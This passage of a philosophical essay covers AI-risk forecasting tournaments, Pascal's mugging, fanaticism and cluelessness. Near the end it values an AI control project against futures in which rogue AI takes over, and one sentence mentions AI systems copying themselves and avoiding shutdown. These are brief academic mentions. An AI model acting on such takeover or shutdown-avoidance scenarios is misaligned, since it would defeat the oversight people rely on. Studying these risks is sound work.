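Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and those who work on its dangers spend much of their time with others who share their worries. The forecasting community also overlaps with the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the risks were too small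 to be worth their time.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 42% of the AI experts had attended such meetups and that they gave the highest 42% of the extinction estimates. The median among the other experts would then lie at the 29th percentile of the whole group, not far above 0.25%, and the entire gap between experts and superforecasters could disappear. The real overlap is surely less than perfect, and meetups may attract people who were already worried for good reasons, but a difference in recruitment might explain a large part of the gap.

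The tournament's estimates may also be too low. The experts most worried about AI may have been too busy trying to reduce the danger to spend months in a tournament. Karger doubts that this mattered much, because the experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys, but this is weak evidence because the same people may have been too busy for those surveys too. Superforecasters earned their title on short-run questions, where predicting little change is usually right, and this may have selected people who are slow to expect something unprecedented. A reader of the institute's announcement added that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both did well in other contests, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. These are only two examples, but they show that forecasters with good records can be more concerned about AI.

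Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. They may share a general belief that civilisation is fragile, or they may think that AI will make the other dangers worse. Karger sees no way to tell from the data whether these people are too pessimistic or the others too optimistic. Another reader suggested recruiting university researchers from unrelated fields, with similar demands on their time, to see whether such tournaments attract people with unusual views. A better test would be to pay a randomly chosen group enough to take part.

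### What 2030 could reveal

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Their topics include US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in OECD countries who are working or looking for work, global temperature and the number of serious public health emergencies. The institute can then check whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from those who forecast accurately two or three years ahead.

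One forecasting question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered, according to Forecasting Research Institute figures. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups considered that outcome very likely.

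The same is true of most questions that could change people's minds about extinction. In the 2023 follow-up, the concerned participants and the sceptics said how they would revise their estimates after various possible events. On average, the answer to even the most informative question would close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the groups by 2030. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's initial 25%.

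## Should a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what we do?

In an expected-value calculation, any probability above zero can matter if the outcome is large enough, even a probability too small for any track record to measure. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But even if we put its probability at a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives an unimaginable number of expected deaths.

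*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. In return for the wallet, an unarmed mugger promises to use magic to give him 10^18 extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that this will happen is 10^-16, so his expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days. That is more than the one day he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

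Pascal could refuse if his credence fell quickly enough as the promise grew. He does reason this way early in the story, when he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100, and Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's credence in a promise of N days were always below 1/N, the expected value of any promise would be less than one day. Yudkowsky's version is meant to block this reply. In a common formalisation of the preference for simple explanations, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Adding an arrow takes only a few bits, but it increases the number of victims by a much larger factor than it reduces the probability.

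Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* cites a reply by the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed tying the probability to the number of people at stake. If one person can decide the fate of N others, very few people can be in that position, so anyone's chance of being in it should be around 1/N. This defeats the mugger, but it also makes some beliefs almost impossible to acquire. Someone who applied it to 10^52 future people would need practically unlimited evidence before believing that their own choices might affect them all.

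If Pascal makes a mistake, it is fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. The expected-value rule implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. If a certain good is worth v, then a chance ε of any prize worth more than v/ε has a higher expected value. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

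### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that replacing the expected-value rule does not remove the problem. Suppose a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and lowers the chance of winning by 0.1%.

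| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 6,900 | 10^6,900 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent, yet a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this verdict recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Avoiding it requires giving up transitivity or holding that at least one trade is not an improvement. They call the second option timidity, the view that at some point a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.

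Giving up transitivity creates a practical problem. A person who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the last, would pay the devil a fee to swap the last for the first, and could then repeat the cycle and pay again.

Timidity can mean refusing to gamble with modest and unlikely prizes as well as with prizes that are already fantastic, so it may be less harmless than it seems. Suppose a timid person thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The 10% chance could be a raffle in which the winning ticket starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, with a 1% risk of a fault that leaves it saving 999. Another adjustment raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. If the ticket wins, each adjustment almost certainly multiplies the number of people saved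 by ten, and at worst reduces it by one. After 1,000 adjustments, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves no one. The timid person thinks this is no better than the original raffle, so they must have turned down at least one of the adjustments.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people's first thought is to treat a probability like 10^-16 as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends it. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death. The usual defence of the expected-value rule is that gains and losses average out over many choices, but each of us lives only once, and nobody lives long enough for a 10^-16 chance to come up.

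Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this matters less in ethics than in planning one's own life. What happens to the world depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some long shots will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would want to maximise expected value throughout. This reasoning works well for charities that each have an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, but less well for a chance of 10^-16, which would need about ten quadrillion attempts to expect one success, or for human extinction, which can happen only once.

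In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Smith looks for a way to deal with paradoxical gambles. According to Wilkinson, Smith argues that human precision is limited, so any practical rule must allow a margin of error, and if people may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too, so people could then ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred version avoids this by letting the threshold vary from case to case, but it also allows fanaticism, because in a gamble with finitely many outcomes he would set the threshold below the probability of the least likely one.

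Any fixed threshold still permits some extreme gambles. If the threshold is one in a million, the dying person should accept 13,808 of the devil's trades, leaving them an almost exactly one-in-a-million chance of survival. Just below that threshold, even a 10^80-fold increase in the prize makes no difference.

Whether a danger falls below the threshold also depends on how one describes it. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a risk of one in 100 per century is a risk of about one in five billion per minute. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could therefore ignore the danger minute by minute until it happened. Similarly, an even chance of ten happy years can be divided into a huge number of slightly different possible lives, each with a tiny probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that methods of this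 kind inevitably depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that avoids the problem of dividing up outcomes. One ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. The ten happy years then count however finely one describes them, because together they fill half of the ranking. But Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise method of discounting, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like fanaticism or to circular preferences.

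Perhaps we should look at why an outcome is unlikely instead of at its probability. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares the mugger with a warlord who offers, for some pocket change, to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two chances are equally small, most people would refuse the mugger and accept the warlord's offer. Kaczmarek argues that this is because snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world and magic does not. On this view, we may ignore an outcome if it could happen only under theories of how the world works that we hardly believe. This matches common sense better than a probability threshold does. It is less helpful with digital minds that fill the galaxy, since people disagree about whether they would be a surprising development or are a fantasy.

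### A limit on value

Another approach is to keep every probability, however small, but limit the value of the prize, using what decision theorists call a bounded utility function. Suppose extra happy days are worth less and less to Pascal, so that even an infinite number could never be worth more than a million ordinary days. The mugger's promise is then worth at most 10^6 × 10^-16 = 10^-10 of a day, or about nine millionths of a second.

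A limit on value is more plausible for one person's pleasures than for lives. Saving a child does not seem less important because many other people exist, but it would have to become less important as total value approached the limit. A limit on bad outcomes is even harder to accept, because it implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, adding more makes almost no difference.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a limit on value also produces extreme caution. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the limit, and someone can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. The second gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The extra happy years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can be enough to favour the first toss.

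A limit does not rule out long shots either. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia believe that their ancestors lived just as well, but cannot exclude the possibility that a conspiracy hid a terrible past. If history was as good as they think, the world is already close to the limit, so a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and helps them only if the conspiracy theory is true, may therefore be better.

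Wilkinson proves that everyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept at least one of these oddities. It seems reasonable that multiplying all the values at stake by the same amount should not change which gamble is better. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 2,000 people is better than saving one person for certain, then a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving two trillion should be better than saving a billion for certain. A limit on value can reverse the second ranking. Thresholds can avoid this reversal, but only by letting tiny differences in probability decide which gamble is better.

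Someone who thinks value probably has a limit may still end up a fanatic. Suppose they have 99% credence in a theory with a limit and 1% in one without, and they add up the utilities from both, weighted by credence. The sum has no upper limit, because 1% of an unlimited quantity is unlimited. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible objection to treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. One alternative is to act only on the theory one finds most likely.

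### Lives on a distant planet

Wilkinson's strongest arguments for fanaticism start from the premise that events we cannot affect should not change what we ought to do. Kosonen presents a version with simple numbers. Kepler-186f is a planet about 500 light-years away, and nothing we do now will change how many people live there.

Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million might have to choose between two acts. The first has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of creating a trillion happy lives, and the second has a 0.2-in-a-million chance of creating one. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that one happy life will begin on Kepler-186f, a planet the person cannot influence, in exactly the circumstances in which the first act would succeed. Counting both planets, the first act gives a 0.9-in-a-million chance of a trillion and one lives, which is still below the threshold, while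 the second gives a 1.1-in-a-million chance of one life, which is above it. Under their rule, the person should therefore choose the second act, even though it has a smaller chance of producing a much smaller benefit.

They could reply that they count only the difference they make. Another example shows the problem with this reply. Suppose Safe creates one happy life for certain, while Risky has a 1% chance of creating 101. If Risky would succeed, nobody new is born on Kepler-186f. Otherwise, the number of new lives there is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, so each number has an overall chance of 0.99%.

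With Safe, the two planets together have a 1% chance of one new life and a 0.99% chance of each number from 2 to 101. With Risky, they have a 1% chance of 101 new lives and a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. The only difference is that Risky moves 0.01 percentage points of probability from one life to 101 lives. Anyone who thinks more happy lives are better must therefore prefer Risky for the two planets together. If Kepler-186f is irrelevant, Risky is also better on Earth. The same argument works with a one-in-a-million chance of slightly over a million lives, and with any smaller probability, so it leads to fanaticism without assuming the expected-value rule.

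Wilkinson imagines that nobody knows how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and that the range of possibilities is wide enough for the same kind of reasoning to favour Risky. A person who rejects fanaticism must then choose Risky, even though they know they would choose Safe if archaeologists discovered everything about the Indus Valley, whatever the discoveries were. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. He also thinks that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust, citing a study in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

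### Games without a largest prize

The principle that distant planets are irrelevant also has a problem. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Suppose the game creates 2 happy lives if the coin lands heads on the first toss, 4 if it first does so on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ...), so the total is infinite. A reduced game that creates one life fewer in every case is clearly worse. If distant planets are irrelevant, playing the full game on both Earth and Kepler-186f must be better than playing the reduced game on both.

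Kosonen notes that one can arrange the games so that this is false. If the same coin decides both full games, together they create 4, 8, 16 and so on lives, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The reduced games can be linked so that exactly one of them ends on the first toss. That game creates one life and the other creates 3, 7, 15 and so on, so the totals are again 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. The two pairs therefore offer the same prospects, although the principle implies that one pair is better.

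A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the example with 101 lives still holds. But because the principle fails in infinite cases, it supports fanaticism less strongly than it first seemed to.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that for any fanatic there is a game with only finite prizes that the fanatic would rather play than have any of those prizes. After winning, the fanatic would always rather give up the prize and play again. A casino could charge a fee for each new game, and the fanatic would never leave with a prize.

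Infinite prizes make the problem worse. If eternal life is better than any finite number of years, a fanatic must prefer the slightest chance of it to any finite good. As in Pascal's wager, every act with some chance of success, however small, then has infinite expected value. Ranking acts by their chance of an infinite reward can tell them apart, but then finite goods matter only for breaking ties. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as they become increasingly certain that it will fail.

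In practice, the best way to promote infinite value might be to help civilisation survive, which is also good for finite reasons. But the main reason not to smoke would then be to improve one's chance of living until somebody discovers how to give people infinite value. Some people hope that the chances of infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that exact cancellation in every case would be suspiciously convenient.

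Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism, and Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against it are untenable in full generality. Beckstead and Thomas leave the paradox open. Their caution seems right, since each side's best arguments are that the other's view has absurd implications. A small probability is therefore not enough to dismiss a calculation, but nobody has yet given a good reason to pay a stranger who promises an enormous reward that he will almost certainly not deliver.

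### Estimates that are too good to be true

The devil's probabilities are known exactly, but real estimates contain errors, which raises a different objection that applies even if the expected-value rule is correct. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten programmes would each save exactly 100 lives, and an analyst's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 177, or about 408 if the standard deviation is 200. Someone who picks the programme with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to save fewer lives than estimated, and the shortfall grows as the estimates get noisier. If some programmes are much harder to assess than others, the hard ones are also more likely to get the highest estimate.

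For example, the biosecurity programme at first appeared to save a year of life for 12.5 cents, but Thorstad's corrections raised the estimated cost to at least $50.

In a 2011 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky proposed combining each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect of such a programme before seeing the estimate. Suppose the good that programmes do per dollar follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If an estimate x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

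(σ² × m + s² × x) / (σ² + s²)

This averages the prior mean and the estimate, giving the estimate less weight the noisier it is. If the typical programme does 1 unit of good per dollar and s is also 1, a careful estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5.5, while a speculative estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 1.001. The programme that looked a hundred times better now looks less than a fifth as good. If errors grow in proportion to estimates, promising more makes the corrected value fall back towards 1, which is what Pascal needs to resist the mugger. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story along similar lines, with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

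But the size of the correction depends heavily on the prior. The normal distribution in the example puts the chance that any programme is really 1,000 times as good as average below 10^-200,000, which is far too confident. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, while the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, so good uses of money can differ by a factor of 2,500. Suppose instead that programmes typically differ from one another by a factor of ten, and that the speculative estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. If both the differences and the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the estimate of 1,000 becomes an expected value of about 120. The correction is still large, but the speculative programme remains easily the better choice. Under this prior, the corrected value also rises with the size of the promise, so the mugger can again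 gain by promising more.

Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to reduce speculative estimates, but it does not show how much to reduce them. It also does not apply to the devil's trades, because the probabilities in those trades contain no error to correct.

### Voters, seat belts and extinction

Most published estimates of existential risk from AI, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% or Carlsmith's 5%, are far larger than Pascal's 10^-16. But a decision depends on how much an act changes the risk. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by one in 100,000. At that rate, a $1,000 donation would lower it by one in 100 billion, which most of the proposed thresholds would probably exclude.

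Voting also involves a small chance of a large outcome. Suppose a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would bring each of 100 million people a benefit worth $100. The vote then has an expected value of $1,000. Few people consider it fanatical to vote for this reason, even though the vote almost certainly makes no difference. If every voter ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would vote, although together they decide the result. The same objection applies to donors who ignore their own small contributions to a large programme. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that the case for longtermism can hold even if we discount small probabilities.

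The comparison works only if the donors together have a reasonable chance of success. Voters together are certain to choose a government, but donors can at most remove the risk that exists. If the risk from AI is 5% and a worldwide effort could remove a fifth of it, the effort has a 1% chance of saving humanity. If the risk is one in a trillion, no amount of cooperation can raise the chance of saving humanity above one in a trillion. The total risk doesn't affect the expected value of an act that lowers it by a fixed amount, but it matters to anyone who wants to avoid chasing tiny probabilities.

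Seat belts and safety rules also differ from programmes against extinction because their small chances of success add up over many uses. Suppose a belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a driver's life on each trip. Over 50,000 trips, the chance is about one in 200. Greaves and MacAskill cite such precautions to show that acting on small probabilities is normal. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but replies that people wear one to reduce their overall risk, so the habit does not justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. If an airline safety rule prevents a crash on one flight in a hundred million and there are 40 million flights a year, it prevents a crash about every two and a half years. A regulator can be nearly certain that the rule will eventually save lives, but nobody can be that sure about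 a programme against extinction, even a sensible one.

The case for some of these programmes doesn't depend on an enormous outcome. If spending $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one in 100,000, it saves an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each. That is about three times what it costs to save a life with bednets, but far below the $10 million the US government uses as the value of saving a life. Most of the doubt about this figure is about whether the spending would work, and ignoring probabilities below some threshold does little to resolve that.

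The calculations that start from 10^52 future lives are much closer to the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with realistic assumptions about humanity's long-term future, and the mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub. An everyday act could conceivably affect that future, though the probability is infinitesimal. If buying the drink has a 10^-40 chance of saving 10^52 lives, it saves a trillion lives in expectation.

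## What if we cannot foresee even the kinds of outcome that matter?

If buying a stranger a drink has a 10^-40 chance of saving 10^52 future lives, refusing might have the same chance of saving them. When the two chances are equal, they cancel out, and the buyer can decide on ordinary grounds such as the price of the drink. Other acts are harder to assess because there are specific reasons to expect them to improve the far future and different reasons to expect them to make it worse. A person is clueless about a choice between two acts when they have no justified view on which has the better total consequences. Some philosophers think we may be clueless about almost everything we do, including our attempts to prevent extinction.

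### Helping someone across the road

The philosopher James Lenman made the classic case for cluelessness in 2000. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, traces it to the thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to count all of them, and they go on for as long as history does. Mogensen retells a priest's story about his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau, Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

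Much less dramatic acts also change history. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys, and they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. The differences between these lives will matter far more than the help the old lady received.

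The number of people affected by an act probably grows with each generation, though the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that such effects fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects also won't actually cancel out. Suppose helping an old lady has 10,000 independent side effects, each as large as the help itself and equally likely to be good or bad. The numbers of good and bad side effects will differ by about 80 on average, so their net effect, good or bad, will almost certainly be larger than the help. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

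Helping still has the higher expected value. For every story in which helping leads to the birth of a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel exactly in the calculation, so only the direct benefit of helping remains. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman had rejected the reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory results when people divide up the possibilities differently. Greaves answers that some restricted version of the principle must be right, even if nobody can yet state it exactly. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely be 50% confident of heads. *consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no such principle is needed, because saving a child has an expected value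 of one life unless a critic gives a reason to change that figure.

### Bednets and Batkid

Sometimes there are reasons on the other side. In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity for critically ill children, let a boy who had just finished treatment for leukaemia spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick, "Batkid". The event cost about $105,000. Mogensen compares the foundation with a charity that distributes bednets against malaria and, at the time, saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The money for that day could have saved 23 children.

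This comparison leaves out what happens afterwards. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it, because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Mogensen cites studies on both sides. A larger population would probably produce more inventions but also put more strain on the natural world. Foreign donors who pay for health care may weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. If 10^14 people are still to come, a change of one in 100 trillion in that risk is worth as much in expectation as one child's life.

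Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Unlike the stories about dictators, the arguments about population are not mirror images of one another, so we have no reason to think they cancel out, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

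### A set of probabilities

When evidence conflicts, we can make a best guess and calculate with it. Greaves and Mogensen explore an alternative, imprecise probabilities, where a person's credence in a claim is a set of all the values that the evidence leaves open. For the claim that bednets increase the population, the set might include every probability from 30% to 80%. When the person faces a decision, the set contains complete probability distributions over the possible outcomes, and each distribution gives its own expected value for every act.

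The expected-value rule no longer applies, because an act now has many expected values. Mogensen considers replacing it with the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless another option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a donor can either save one life with bednets or grant a wish that is worth a thousandth of a life and has no long-term effects. Suppose also that 10^14 people are still to come. On the evidence, the bednets could raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to one in ten trillion (10^-13), or up to ten expected lives.

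| Effect of bednets on extinction risk | Value of bednets, in lives | Value of the wish, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 10^-13 | 11 | 0.001 |
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| Raise it by 10^-13 | −9 | 0.001 |

Neither option is better under every distribution, so the donor may choose either. This differs from a tie, in which any small improvement to one option makes it the better choice. If the price of bednets fell by half, the donation would save two lives and its value would range from −8 to 12, so the donor could still choose either. The donation would have to save more than ten lives to be better under every distribution.

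Mogensen concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good, has imprecise probabilities and follows the maximality rule need not prefer either bednets or Make-A-Wish to the other. He expects the same to hold for other leading health charities, and he doubts that programmes aimed at the far future would do better, because there is so little evidence that they work. He cannot prove that the donor's set of probability distributions must include some that are unfavourable to bednets. He is also inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities, but he knows of no decision theory that takes the long term seriously and supports that ranking without understating how uncertain we are.

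The maximality rule also has faults, as Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose someone's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 90%. A bookmaker offers them a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. But each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so the rule allows the person to refuse both and gain nothing. Mogensen thinks the known alternatives have faults at least as serious. Under one of them, for instance, people must act as if the lowest expected value for each option were correct.

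Lewis objects in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that the rule lets a single distribution block a comparison on which all the others agree. More evidence may not solve this. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every possible distribution in their set. Even after a hundred heads in a row, the set will contain some distributions that respond so little to the evidence that they still make another head unlikely. Similarly, a donor could read several good studies showing that bednets increase the population and still have a distribution on which bednets probably don't. One could exclude such distributions, but then the verdict depends on which ones count as too unresponsive, and people have only a vague idea of what their own set contains.

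### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least name the effects that matter, but the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we are unaware of many of them. Unawareness, as he uses the term, covers outcomes nobody has conceived of and outcomes people can describe only in coarse outline, such as "AI takes over". Greaves and MacAskill's paper on longtermism gives the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably never have thought of promoting science.

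DiGiovanni set out his argument in a series of posts in 2025. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a summary with the same title as Greaves's paper, restates the argument with three premises.

The normative premise is about what could justify preferring one act to another impartially, counting everyone's interests equally wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni holds that we must expect an idealised version of ourselves, able to work out all the consequences and add them up, to give the preferred act a higher expected value, and that a sensible rule of thumb is not enough.

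According to the conceptual premise, if we understand the consequences of two acts too coarsely, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank either act above the other, or to rank them equal. The acts are then incomparable, and assigning precise numbers or forcing a best guess cannot change that.

The empirical premise is that our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse. It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. People can still act for other reasons, such as honesty, compassion or love for their families, which DiGiovanni does not question.

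### A project that could help or harm

To support the empirical premise, DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends expected value to cover unawareness. We first list the outcomes we can conceive of and add a catch-all for everything else. We then imagine more specific versions of each outcome and give each version a value. For example, a misaligned superintelligence that takes over might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the accessible universe. Since nobody knows how likely the versions are, we use many probability distributions. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10, a takeover has an expected value of 2 under a distribution that gives the paperclips an 80% chance, and 8 under one that gives them a 20% chance.

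This gives each act a set of expected values, which DiGiovanni calls the act's unawareness-inclusive expected value. He compares acts using a version of the maximality rule, so one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution.

His worked example is a project in AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if their goals conflict with ours. He assumes that the long-term future will soon settle into one of four states. Rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans could impose their values and colonise space, or something else could happen. The project's effect is the change in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value, summed over all four.

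DiGiovanni gives most of these quantities a range. The project might lower the chance of a rogue-AI future by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1, because companies with control techniques may become complacent about misalignment. He values a rogue-AI future at between 0 and 1, a benevolent human future at between 0.2 and 2, a malevolent one at between −0.5 and 0.1, and everything else at between −0.2 and 1.5. The ranges overlap, so a benevolent human future could be worse than a rogue-AI one. The table shows six combinations from these ranges. Each entry is a change in probability, in percentage points, times a value, and the last column adds up the entries.

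| Assumption | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Everything else | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent humans create a very good future | −2 × 0.7 | 1 × 2 | 0.1 × −0.2 | 0.9 × 0 | **+0.58** |
| They create a mediocre one | −2 × 0.7 | 1 × 0.2 | 0.1 × −0.2 | 0.9 × 0 | **−1.22** |
| The project makes rogue AI less likely | −0.5 × 0 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.5 × −0.1 | −1 × 0.5 | **+0.05** |
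| It makes rogue AI more likely | 0.5 × 0 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.5 × −0.1 | −2 × 0.5 | **−0.45** |
| Benevolent humans replace rogue AI | −0.2 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | **+0.10** |
| Mostly something else replaces it | −0.2 × 0.1 | 0.04 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.16 × −0.2 | **−0.03** |

The project helps under some assumptions and causes harm under others, so by DiGiovanni's rule it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. He admits that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" but says this illustrates his point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

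Wide enough ranges would make any project incomparable with doing nothing, so a defender of AI control has two options. One is to take the middle of every range, which gives a net effect of +0.19 in the project's favour. DiGiovanni rejects averaging as arbitrary, and this example supports him. If the highest value for "everything else" were 0 instead of 1.5, the same method would give exactly zero, and it is hard to say which maximum is more reasonable. The better option is to dispute the ranges. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire.

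If he is right, the argument undercuts both confident optimism and confident alarm, because someone who wants to hurry towards superintelligence in the belief that the future will be wonderful has to put a value on these four futures, and so does someone who wants to stop it. The argument does not lower anyone's P(doom). A person could give extinction from AI a 50% chance and still have no impartial justification for either preventing it or allowing it. They would have many other reasons to prevent it, including their own life and the lives of everyone they know.

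### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Greaves and MacAskill treat unawareness as a form of ordinary uncertainty. A choice made with limited information can turn out badly and still have been reasonable given what the person knew. On their view, overlooked possibilities are one more thing people lack information about, and people can group them into a catch-all outcome and give it a probability and a value like any other.

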